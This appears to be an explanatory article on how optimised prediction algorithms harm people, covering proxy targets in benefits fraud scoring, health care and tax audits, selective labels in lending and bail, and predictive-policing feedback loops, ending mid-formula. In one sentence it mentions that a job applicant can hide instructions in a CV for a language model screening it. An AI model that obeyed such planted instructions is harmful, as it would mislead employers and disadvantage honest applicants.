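# Unintended Harm and Security Risk When Optimised Algorithms Make Decisions

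## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an optimised algorithm?

An institution delegates a decision to an algorithm when it lets a computed result settle, or largely settle, what happens to a person, such as whether a bank makes a loan, a judge releases a defendant before trial, or an official opens a file. Many of these algorithms are optimised, meaning that a computer has tuned them on past records to predict some recorded outcome as accurately as possible. They are common in public life, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a 2019 count by which more than 60% of the US population lived in places that used risk scores in decisions about release before trial. It also lists similar tools in hospitals, schools, job centres and child protection. The tuning can hurt people unintentionally, and outsiders can manipulate the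 same systems. Both problems begin in the steps that lead from old records to a decision about someone new.

### From old records to an inspection

A benefits office might receive 1,000 applications a month and have enough inspectors to check 200. An inspector asks for payslips and bank statements and holds the payment until they arrive. The office wants to catch applications that would pay people money they have no right to. Whether an application would do this is the construct, the thing the decision-maker cares about, and no database records it. The office does have several years of closed inspections, each with the application form and a note of whether the inspector cut or refused the award. It picks that note as the target (also called the label), the recorded quantity that the algorithm will learn to predict in place of the construct.

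Training comes next. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns the facts on a form into a score between 0 and 1. For each past application the computer compares the score with what the inspector found and charges a penalty. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. If the inspector cut the award, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Training then searches for the parameters θ that make the average penalty over all n records as small as possible:

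minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ penalty(score(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th form, and yᵢ is 1 if the inspector cut or refused the award and 0 otherwise.

"Optimised" refers only to that line, which has no term for the rent an honest applicant misses while a payment waits, for whether an inspection does any good, or for the law. A designer can account for such things, for instance by weighting one kind of error more heavily than another, but they are left out unless someone thinks to include them.

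The trained model scores each new application, but the office still needs a rule for acting on the scores. It sets a threshold of 0.4 and inspects everyone who scores above it. The office chooses this threshold itself, rather than getting it from training, based on how many inspectors it employs and how many needless inspections it is willing to impose.

The office is invented, but the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar system. People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the department scores those requests for fraud. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public description of the tool, the model was trained on the outcomes of past requests and outputs a probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. In April, Trendall (2026) reported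 in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the tool, which dates from 2021, was still in use.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the invented office borrows extra staff for one month and inspects all 1,000 applications, whatever their scores, to learn which ones were wrong.

| Score | Average score | Applicants | Award cut or refused | Award correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4 (flagged) | 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
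| 0.1 to 0.4 | 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Below 0.1 | 4% | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| All | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes. In the middle row the average score is 20%, and 60 of the 300 applications, also 20%, turned out to be wrong. The other two rows match as well (120 of 200 is 60%, 20 of 500 is 4%), so the model is well calibrated at this level of detail. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) applies the same standard to predictions about patients. Its simulations suggest that the latest pretrained models for tables of data need as much data to become well calibrated as penalised logistic regression, a much older technique. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a model that gave every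 applicant a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated here but would not help anyone choose whom to inspect.

Such a model cannot rank people by risk. Ranking ability is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC can't be calculated from the table because the calculation needs all 1,000 individual scores. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the calibration.

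Three further measures all start from the 80 people whom the model flagged although their applications were correct, and they differ only in what they divide by:

- The false positive rate divides by everyone who should not have been flagged: 80 of 800, or 10%.
- The false discovery rate divides by everyone the model flagged: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- The share wrongly flagged divides by everyone in the group: 80 of 1,000, or 8%.

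A press office would presumably quote the 8%, but the 40% is more useful to an inspector who opens a flagged file. The model's accuracy, the share of applications it sorts correctly, is 84%, but flagging nobody would give an accuracy of 80%.

If the office lowers its threshold to 0.1, the model and its AUC stay the same, but the office now inspects 500 people and catches 180 of the 200 wrong applications, up from 120. It also inspects 320 people whose applications are correct, so the false positive rate rises to 40%, the false discovery rate to 64% and the share of all applicants wrongly flagged to 32%.

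These distinctions matter when reading official figures. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the tool, compares groups of claimants on the share of requests that the model rated high-risk and on the share of those ratings that proved correct, meaning that an official went on to refuse the payment. The second share is 100% minus the false discovery rate. The assessment also reports that the model is around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group. The invented office does equally well, since 60% of its flags are right, against 20% for a random draw. But this ratio means little without the base rate. If only 5% of applications were wrong, a model that did three times as well as chance would be right about only 15% of the people it flagged.

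### Predictive optimisation

The benefits office is an example of what *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The paper illustrates the definition with four ways to run college admissions. Predicting each applicant's first-year grades and admitting those with the highest predicted grades counts as predictive optimisation. A fixed cut-off on test scores does not, because it involves no machine learning. Neither does a model that imitates past admissions officers, because it copies their judgments instead of predicting an outcome. Ranking high schools by how well their pupils are predicted to do at college is also excluded, because the resulting decisions are about schools, not individuals.

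The benefits office seems close enough to the definition, because its model predicts the result of an inspection that has not yet happened. One could object that an application is already right or wrong on the day it arrives. Wang and colleagues accept that the definition has blurry edges, and say their analysis applies more strongly the closer a system comes to it.

To find out whether the category has real members, they went through 387 reports, articles and web pages. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and the descriptions of data-science competitions with large prizes. They found 47 potential applications and studied eight closely, choosing systems that were consequential, widespread, still in use and well enough documented to criticise. That is good evidence that the practice reaches into many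 parts of life. It is weaker evidence about the typical system, because a search of this kind favours whatever has already drawn attention. Wang and colleagues set out construct, target and decision for all eight, among them a health programme that stands in costs for medical need. Three of the others look like this:

| System | Construct | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (US courts) | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
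| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (a US county) | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Upstart (consumer lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |

The second and third columns differ in every row. An arrest is not the same as a crime, and a second referral to the county may depend as much on the neighbours as on the parents. The survey concludes that such systems are illegitimate until their developers show otherwise. That position needs separate discussion, alongside the tests the survey proposes.

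### How much the institution hands over

At one extreme, the algorithm's output is the decision. Upstart says that more than 75% of its loan decisions are fully automated, and the developer of Velogica, a life-insurance system, says that fewer than 5% of applications go to human underwriters. Wang and colleagues collected both figures from the developers' marketing.

More often the algorithm makes a recommendation and an official decides. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluations should then cover the prediction, the human decision and the outcome, because most such tools are tested for accuracy but not for whether they leave anyone better off. It can also be hard to separate the recommendation from the decision. In the assessment of its advances model, DWP says there is "no automated decision making", since an employee rules on every request the model flags. But the assessment also mentions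 requests that are "approved automatically", meaning those that no fraud control picked out. A low score therefore helps a request get paid without any official looking at it. The model, rather than the employee, also largely determines who has to go through a check.

Official language tends to pass over a model's role in choosing which cases officials review. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Lilian Greenwood, answering for the department, was asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation. She replied that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even if a model chooses whose claim an official reviews. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review,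 with staff making all the decisions.

In a third arrangement, the institution does no training. It gives a language model a written instruction and some documents, and asks it to rate or rank the people in them. The developer optimised the model on general text, not on a target drawn from the institution's records, so its error rate is unknown until somebody compares its verdicts with what later happened. The results also depend a good deal on the form of the question. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs, using six assessment formats that ranged from pass/fail to a ranked list. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the CVs affected which candidate they chose.

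A model may also rank the same people differently each time it is asked. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used records of homeless households in St. Louis and repeatedly asked two small open models which household in a pair should get scarce transitional housing. They combined the answers into a full ranking, then repeated the exercise. The agreement between a single model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

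Part of that disagreement may come from sampling, since each ranking used only about 40% of the possible pairs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, separates two problems. A model's judgements can be inconsistent within a run, putting A above B, B above C and C above A, or its rankings can change between runs. Of the three models tested, the most consistent within a run was never the most stable between runs. All three were small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are dated, but an office that wanted to rank people this way would still need to check for both problems.

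### Why institutions do it, and two ways it goes wrong

For DWP, the appeal of using a model is mainly speed and cost. Before it had the model and other data-driven controls, it required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, and in 2024/25 it paid 1.4 million advances. Such models are also cheap to set up because they run on data the institution already holds, as *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* points out. Another attraction is consistency, because a formula at least treats identical forms identically. Wang and colleagues, who criticise these systems, concede that human judgment is noisy, expensive and biased, and that the fixed rules of a bureaucracy are often crude and seldom tested.

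Claims about an algorithm's accuracy deserve more suspicion. Epic, a large US health-software company, advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wang and colleagues report that outside researchers measured 0.63, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool. A programme can also achieve little even when its predictions are accurate. Liu and colleagues compare two studies of programmes that use predictions to help students graduate. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system found weak effects or none, while a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Delegating decisions to an algorithm can therefore improve outcomes, but a good score on past records does not guarantee that it will.

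Delegating a decision can go wrong in two different ways. One is harm that occurs even though no one attacks the system and it does what its designers built it to do. In the invented office, 80 people a month with correct applications wait for their money while an inspector checks their payslips. This kind of harm will be larger and harder to see if the target is a poor stand-in for the construct, or if the old inspections concentrated on certain kinds of household.

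The other danger is that people deliberately manipulate the algorithm. If a score decides who escapes inspection, a fraudster has a reason to learn which answers keep it low. A job applicant can hide instructions in a CV for the language model that reads it. DWP evidently takes this risk seriously. It withholds the model's architecture and training data from its public description under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, the law enforcement exemption. This keeps the details from fraudsters, but also from honest claimants who want to know why an official is checking their request.

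## How can an accurate prediction harm the people it scores?

An algorithm can predict its target well and still harm people, because the target is only a stand-in for what the institution cares about. Ranking people by the stand-in may do little damage if it is off by the same amount for everyone. But if it is off by more for some groups than for others, an accurate model will reproduce that difference in its scores.

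*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the founding study of this problem. It examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients for care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders can rarely inspect such products, but the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, along with the patients' later medical records, so they could find the source of the bias.

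### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the algorithm scored patients using their insurance claims from the year before, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It asked primary care doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th, but the doctors' choices corrected only a little of the bias the researchers found.

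The construct here was a patient's need for care, and the target was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This choice was reasonable because sicker people cost more on average, insurers record costs precisely, and the programmes exist partly to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

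The algorithm's score was roughly calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. These counts may understate the gap, because they include only recorded diagnoses and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

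Spending connects the two findings. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Among people with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients also had lower bills for specialists and surgery and higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Their data provide much stronger evidence for the spending gap than for its causes.

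### Why a better prediction of cost would not have helped

Let R be the score, C the patient's cost in the following year and H the number of chronic conditions, with B and W for the two groups. E[C | R, B] then means the average cost of Black patients who have score R. A score that treats the groups alike on cost satisfies the first line below, and one that treats them alike on health satisfies the second:

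E[C | R, B] = E[C | R, W]

E[H | R, B] = E[H | R, W]

The hospital's score came close to meeting the first condition and failed the second. To see why it could hardly meet both, suppose that each extra condition adds b dollars to a patient's cost, and that a Black patient costs d dollars less than an equally ill White patient. If all other influences on cost average out to the same amount, a, in both groups at every score, then:

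E[C | R, W] = a + b × E[H | R, W]

E[C | R, B] = a + b × E[H | R, B] − d

Calibration for cost makes the two left-hand sides equal, and rearranging gives:

E[H | R, B] − E[H | R, W] = d / b

If d were $1,800 and b were $3,000 (a figure invented for the example), Black patients would have 0.6 more conditions than White patients at every score. This gap doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so halving the errors in predicting cost would not change it. To close the gap, the model would have to give Black patients the same score as White patients who cost d dollars more, and anyone checking it against actual spending would count that as a mistake.

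Real spending doesn't rise in such a straight line, but the direction of the gap depends mainly on spending rising with illness and being lower for one group when equally ill. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't help, because they include last year's costs, which presumably already reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

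| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group. The group then accounted for about a quarter less of the hospital's spending, so the new target is worse for finding expensive patients but better for finding ill ones.

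The study's best-known figures come from a separate simulation. The researchers kept the original scores and compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which aren't known when a model makes its predictions. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the original bias, and the 26.7% is a better guide to what retraining can achieve.

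After their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own records of about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on stored records, so it did not measure any change in the care patients received. At publication, the teams were still planning to include an improved version in a future release.

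A count of chronic conditions is itself a stand-in for whether a patient would benefit from the programme, which is what a hospital ultimately wants to know. The hospital assumes that the people with the greatest needs would benefit most, but neither the original algorithm nor the retrained ones measured whether this is true.

### What selection does to a noisy measure

In the hospital, the difference between cost and need varied by race. A purely random mismatch also causes trouble once an institution selects the people with extreme scores.

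Suppose a score S is the sum of a person's need N and some random noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The noise averages zero, so need and score have the same average, μ. For people with a score of s, average need is then:

E[N | S = s] = μ + (variance of N ÷ (variance of N + variance of noise)) × (s − μ)

When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so people chosen for extreme scores have, on average, only half the excess need that their scores suggest. If average need is 50 and both standard deviations are 10, people who score 80 have an average need of 65, which is 15 points above the mean rather than 30. This happens because a need of 80 is very rare, much rarer than a need of about 65 combined with 15 points of noise.

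A programme that admitted the top 3% by this score would take people with an average score of 82 and an average need of 66. If it could measure need directly, the people it admitted would have an average need of 73. The developer can calibrate the scores by moving each one halfway to the average. This doesn't change their order, so the programme would still admit the same people unless it had a better measure of need.

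This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tracks a goal less well once people select on it or aim at it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide the law into four forms and call this one regressional. In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at extreme values. For example, the costliest patients might be people who had a single expensive operation and need little help afterwards. In the causal form, an institution tries to reach a goal by changing a measure that does not produce it, as when a hospital lowers its costs and expects its patients to become healthier. In the adversarial form, people change their behaviour to get a better score, which is a security problem as well as an accuracy problem.

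### Choosing what a tax audit should find

In the hospital case, the developer used cost because need was hard to measure. An institution can also create a disparity by choosing which of several measurable things to pursue. The clearest evidence comes from US tax audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). This credit for workers on low and moderate incomes is refundable, meaning that the government pays out any part that exceeds the tax a person owes. An audit can hurt claimants who have done nothing wrong, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) typically freezes a low earner's refund until the audit ends.

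Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, which yields a range. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Part of the reason is that Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants of any race more than most people. But it also audited Black claimants at a much higher rate than other claimants.

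To find out where that gap came from, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit, using the results of IRS audits of randomly selected taxpayers. Those audits show how much tax people underreported, whether or not they looked suspicious. The simulated rules all audited the same share of EITC claimants, about 1.45%, but were designed to maximise different things. The "perfect knowledge" rows show rules that rank returns by what the random audits found, which no agency could know in advance.

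| Basis for choosing audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective reverses the disparity. Even a perfect prediction of overclaimed credits would lead the IRS to audit Black claimants almost twice as often as others. The gap is wider when a model predicts the overclaims imperfectly, so accuracy matters somewhat. Elzayn and colleagues think uneven data may contribute. For instance, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's details.

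The reversal comes from the kinds of error people make. Mistakes about credits often concern children, and the random audits found that 26.6% of Black claimants had listed a child or other dependant they were not entitled to claim, against 16.3% of other claimants. The researchers suggest that family structure contributes, because the rules often prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. The largest sums, however, involve people with business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit. This group is disproportionately non-Black. A rule that counts only overclaimed credits gives these returns a low priority, because the credit has a maximum value however much income is hidden. With perfect knowledge, auditors pursuing all underreported tax would find an average of $22,578 per return, compared with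 $9,595 if they pursued overclaimed credits.

There is a case for the IRS's choice. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the agency about $370, while auditing any other EITC return cost about $23. Pursuing all underreported tax would raise the share of audits in the expensive category from 3% to 93%. The extra tax detected would still far exceed the extra cost, according to the study, but in the short run the agency would probably have to audit fewer claimants. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) attributes some of the imbalance to pressure from Congress and two federal watchdogs for more EITC audits. However, Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress does not require the agency to prioritise overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

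The study's main weakness is that the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the simulations only approximate them. But the simulated search for overclaimed credits comes close to the real audit rates, and the agency's main programme for selecting EITC returns looks for people who do not qualify for credits. The objective therefore seems likely to explain much of the gap.

### What the tax agency did next

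The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023, after the researchers had released a working paper. In a letter to Congress that September, the IRS (2023) promised to substantially reduce the number of audits by post that focus on the EITC and certain other credits.

The IRS did reduce its Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits. The division that handles most of them opened 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53%, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The agency also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots. One would test a machine-learning model against the existing selection system. The other, which began in August 2024, looks at business expenses on returns that claim credits. It follows up the idea that auditing more complex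 returns would yield more money with less disparity.

Fewer audits mean that fewer people have their refunds frozen. But if the IRS cut both groups' audits by half, Black claimants would still face about three times the risk of an audit. The new model might narrow that ratio, but in May 2025 TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS said it would compare future results with the disparities in the published research.

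The IRS's measure of success may also have led it to audit the wrong people. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. The IRS tries to keep this rate low as a sign that it is auditing people who broke the rules. But if a taxpayer never answers the audit letter, the IRS disallows the claim and records a change, so the audit looks successful. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Because the IRS plans new audits partly from old results, it could end up choosing people who don't answer letters instead of people who underpay, which is the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes.

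GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the rate without these unanswered audits. The IRS agreed to this and five other recommendations, but GAO still listed all six as open after progress updates in January 2025.

More recent news is mixed. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. Those staff losses probably make it harder for the IRS to shift audits towards business returns, which take more time and skill to examine. In September, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fall overwhelmingly on the two ends of the income scale. Because these figures are about income, they don't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

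### Building the cost of errors into training

Designers who have the right target may still worry that training ignores how harmful particular mistakes are, as it did in the invented benefits office. They commonly respond by penalising the more harmful kind of error more heavily during training, but Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this can backfire.

They compared two procedures, one that built the weights into training and one that trained a model without weights and adjusted its probabilities afterwards to reflect them. They tested both on chest X-rays and on standard collections of labelled photographs, making one category count 99 times as much as any other, as one might if missing a case of pneumonia were far worse than a false alarm. They ran each comparison five times and scored both procedures by the weighted penalty, which the first procedure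 had been trained on.

The second procedure had the lower average penalty in every comparison. The penalty was 7% lower for pneumonia and between 1.4% and 27% lower across all the tests. The effect on final classifications was smaller. On a measure that gives weighted credit for correct answers, the second procedure did about 6% better on pneumonia and no better on two of the other chest conditions.

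Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things that training does: it works out how likely each outcome is, and it decides what to report given that likelihood. Take a simple case with two outcomes and a weight of 99 on pneumonia. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the report with the lowest weighted penalty is:

99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q)

Under the weighted penalty, the best report for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for a patient with a 50% chance it is 99%. These reports are nearly the same even though the patients' risks are very different, so a model that learns to tell the patients apart reduces its penalty only slightly. Under an unweighted penalty, the best reports are 10% and 50%, and learning the difference reduces the penalty more.

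An office that decides by threshold can make the later adjustment by changing the threshold, without retraining. If missing a wrong application is L times as bad as a needless inspection, the office should inspect whenever the predicted probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + L). The benefits office's threshold of 0.4 is right if a miss is 1.5 times as bad. If the office came to think the two were equally bad, it could raise the threshold to 0.5.

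The experiments used images, not records of claimants or borrowers, and the theory allows for cases in which weighted training would do better, such as tasks that are very easy to learn at the start. The results also don't justify ignoring the harm that errors cause, since a model trained without weights and left unadjusted did worse than the weighted one. Neither procedure can fix a bad target, so a hospital that applied either one to a model of medical spending would still be ranking its patients by cost.

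## What can an algorithm not learn from records of past decisions?

The hospital could switch to a better target because its records held diagnoses as well as costs. Many institutions have no outcome for a large share of the people they deal with, because an earlier decision prevented one. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns to court or commits a new crime before trial only if a judge releases that person, so it never learns whether detaining the others was necessary. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are recorded only when an earlier decision allowed them to occur.

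The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* points out that a lender or judge can see the mistakes that come from leniency but not those that come from harshness, which may push both to be harsher. In fraud work the opposite outcomes are missing, because officials learn the truth only about the people they investigate. The records Amsterdam used to train a welfare model had this same limitation.

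### Sixty loans out of a hundred

Suppose 100 people ask a bank for the same loan, and their files show the same income, debts and repayment history. Loan officers interview them and learn facts that the files omit, such as that an applicant's employer is about to close. The officers approve 60 and refuse 40.

| | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate | Does the bank know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 6 | 10% | Yes |
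| Refused | 40 | 16, had they borrowed | 40% | No |
| All | 100 | 22 | 22% | No |

The bank trains a model on the 60 loans. Because the files are identical, the model gives every such applicant a default risk of 10%, which is too low for applicants no officer has vetted. If the bank drops the interviews and lends to anyone with a predicted risk below 15%, it will approve all 100, and 22 will default instead of the expected 10. Sixteen people whom an officer would have turned away will end up with debts they can't repay.

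Testing on the same records will not reveal the error. The usual safeguard is to hold back some records during training and compare the model's predictions with them. If the bank held back 20 of its 60 loans, about two would have ended in default, and the model would look perfectly calibrated. A million more loans approved in the same way would give the same result, because the true rate depends on a number that the bank has never observed, the default rate r among the people it refused:

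true default rate = 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × r

Since r could be anything from 0 to 100%, the bank's records are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 6% and 46%. If the officers had refused people at random, r would be about 10% and the model would be right. If they had refused people who were safer than the ones they approved, perhaps out of prejudice, the model would overstate the risk. The better the officers were at spotting bad risks, the more a model based on their records will underestimate the risk of applicants they haven't screened.

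Courts run this kind of test on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of missing court, of a new arrest and of a new arrest for violence. Missoula County (2023), in Montana, checked it against 1,315 cases and left out defendants who had spent no time on release. It had little choice, since they had had no chance to miss court, but the check therefore provides no direct evidence about this group, which may be large. In Pierce County, 36% of people booked into jail were still detained, and people with higher scores were more likely to be among them, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a project that supports courts using the tool. Outcome data are therefore scarcest for the people the tool rates as highest risk.

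Fairness checks have the same weakness. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a bank which measures this only among its borrowers will always find no gap between groups, because everyone in that sample got a loan, even if the bank refused many good borrowers from one group.

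Retraining on newer records can make a model worse when the model decides which applicants' outcomes the bank observes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. A deliberately simple model with one adjustable number accepts a tenth of them. All of that tenth repay, so each round of training raises the number, which also lowers the scores of the other nine-tenths. The number eventually reaches its limit, whereas training on all applicants would have produced a model that accepted everyone.

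### Patrols and the crimes they record

Police forces can create the same feedback loop when they use crime forecasts to direct patrols. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and the force then follows the forecast and sends them back to the places with the most recorded crime.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested this for drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

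Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest US vendors, and had it choose areas for extra patrols on each day of 2011. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would still have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a final simulation, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The algorithm assigned a steadily higher probability to crime being concentrated in the places it had already picked.

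PredPol has rejected such criticism, saying that its software uses no data on race. The Markup (2021) also noted that the Oakland study did not use the company's actual predictions. HRDAG, the human-rights research group behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That seems right, because the feedback loop follows from the assumption that more patrols find more crime. The racial comparison, however, does depend on the estimates. Drug crime is also an unfavourable test for the algorithm, because buyers rarely report their purchases to the police.

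Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, work out the loop with an urn of coloured balls. A town has one officer and two areas, A and B. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day has three steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
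3. If the officer finds one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

Ideally, the mix of balls would come to match each area's share of crime. If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the mix eventually settles, but every possible final mix is equally likely. The officer might spend nine days in ten in A only because of luck in the first few weeks.

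Now suppose that the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next new ball is black is:

(0.11 × n_B) ÷ (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

With 50 balls of each colour, the chance that the next ball added is black is 52.4%, the same as B's share of the crime. With 60 black and 40 red it is 62.3%, and with 90 black and 10 red it is 90.8%. The chance always exceeds the current share of black balls, so that share tends to keep growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B.

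The drift can be very slow, though. By the same rule, an urn that started with 50 balls of each colour would typically still be only about 60% black after 8,000 recorded crimes. The drift is faster when the areas differ more, or when old records drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's estimates for Oakland, giving the area with the most recorded incidents 3.69 drug crimes a day and the runner-up 2.82. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed in each round. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

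Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the urn gives equal weight to residents' reports and patrol discoveries, the busier area's share of the balls, s, settles where

s = λ₁(1 + s) ÷ (λ₁(1 + s) + λ₂(2 − s))

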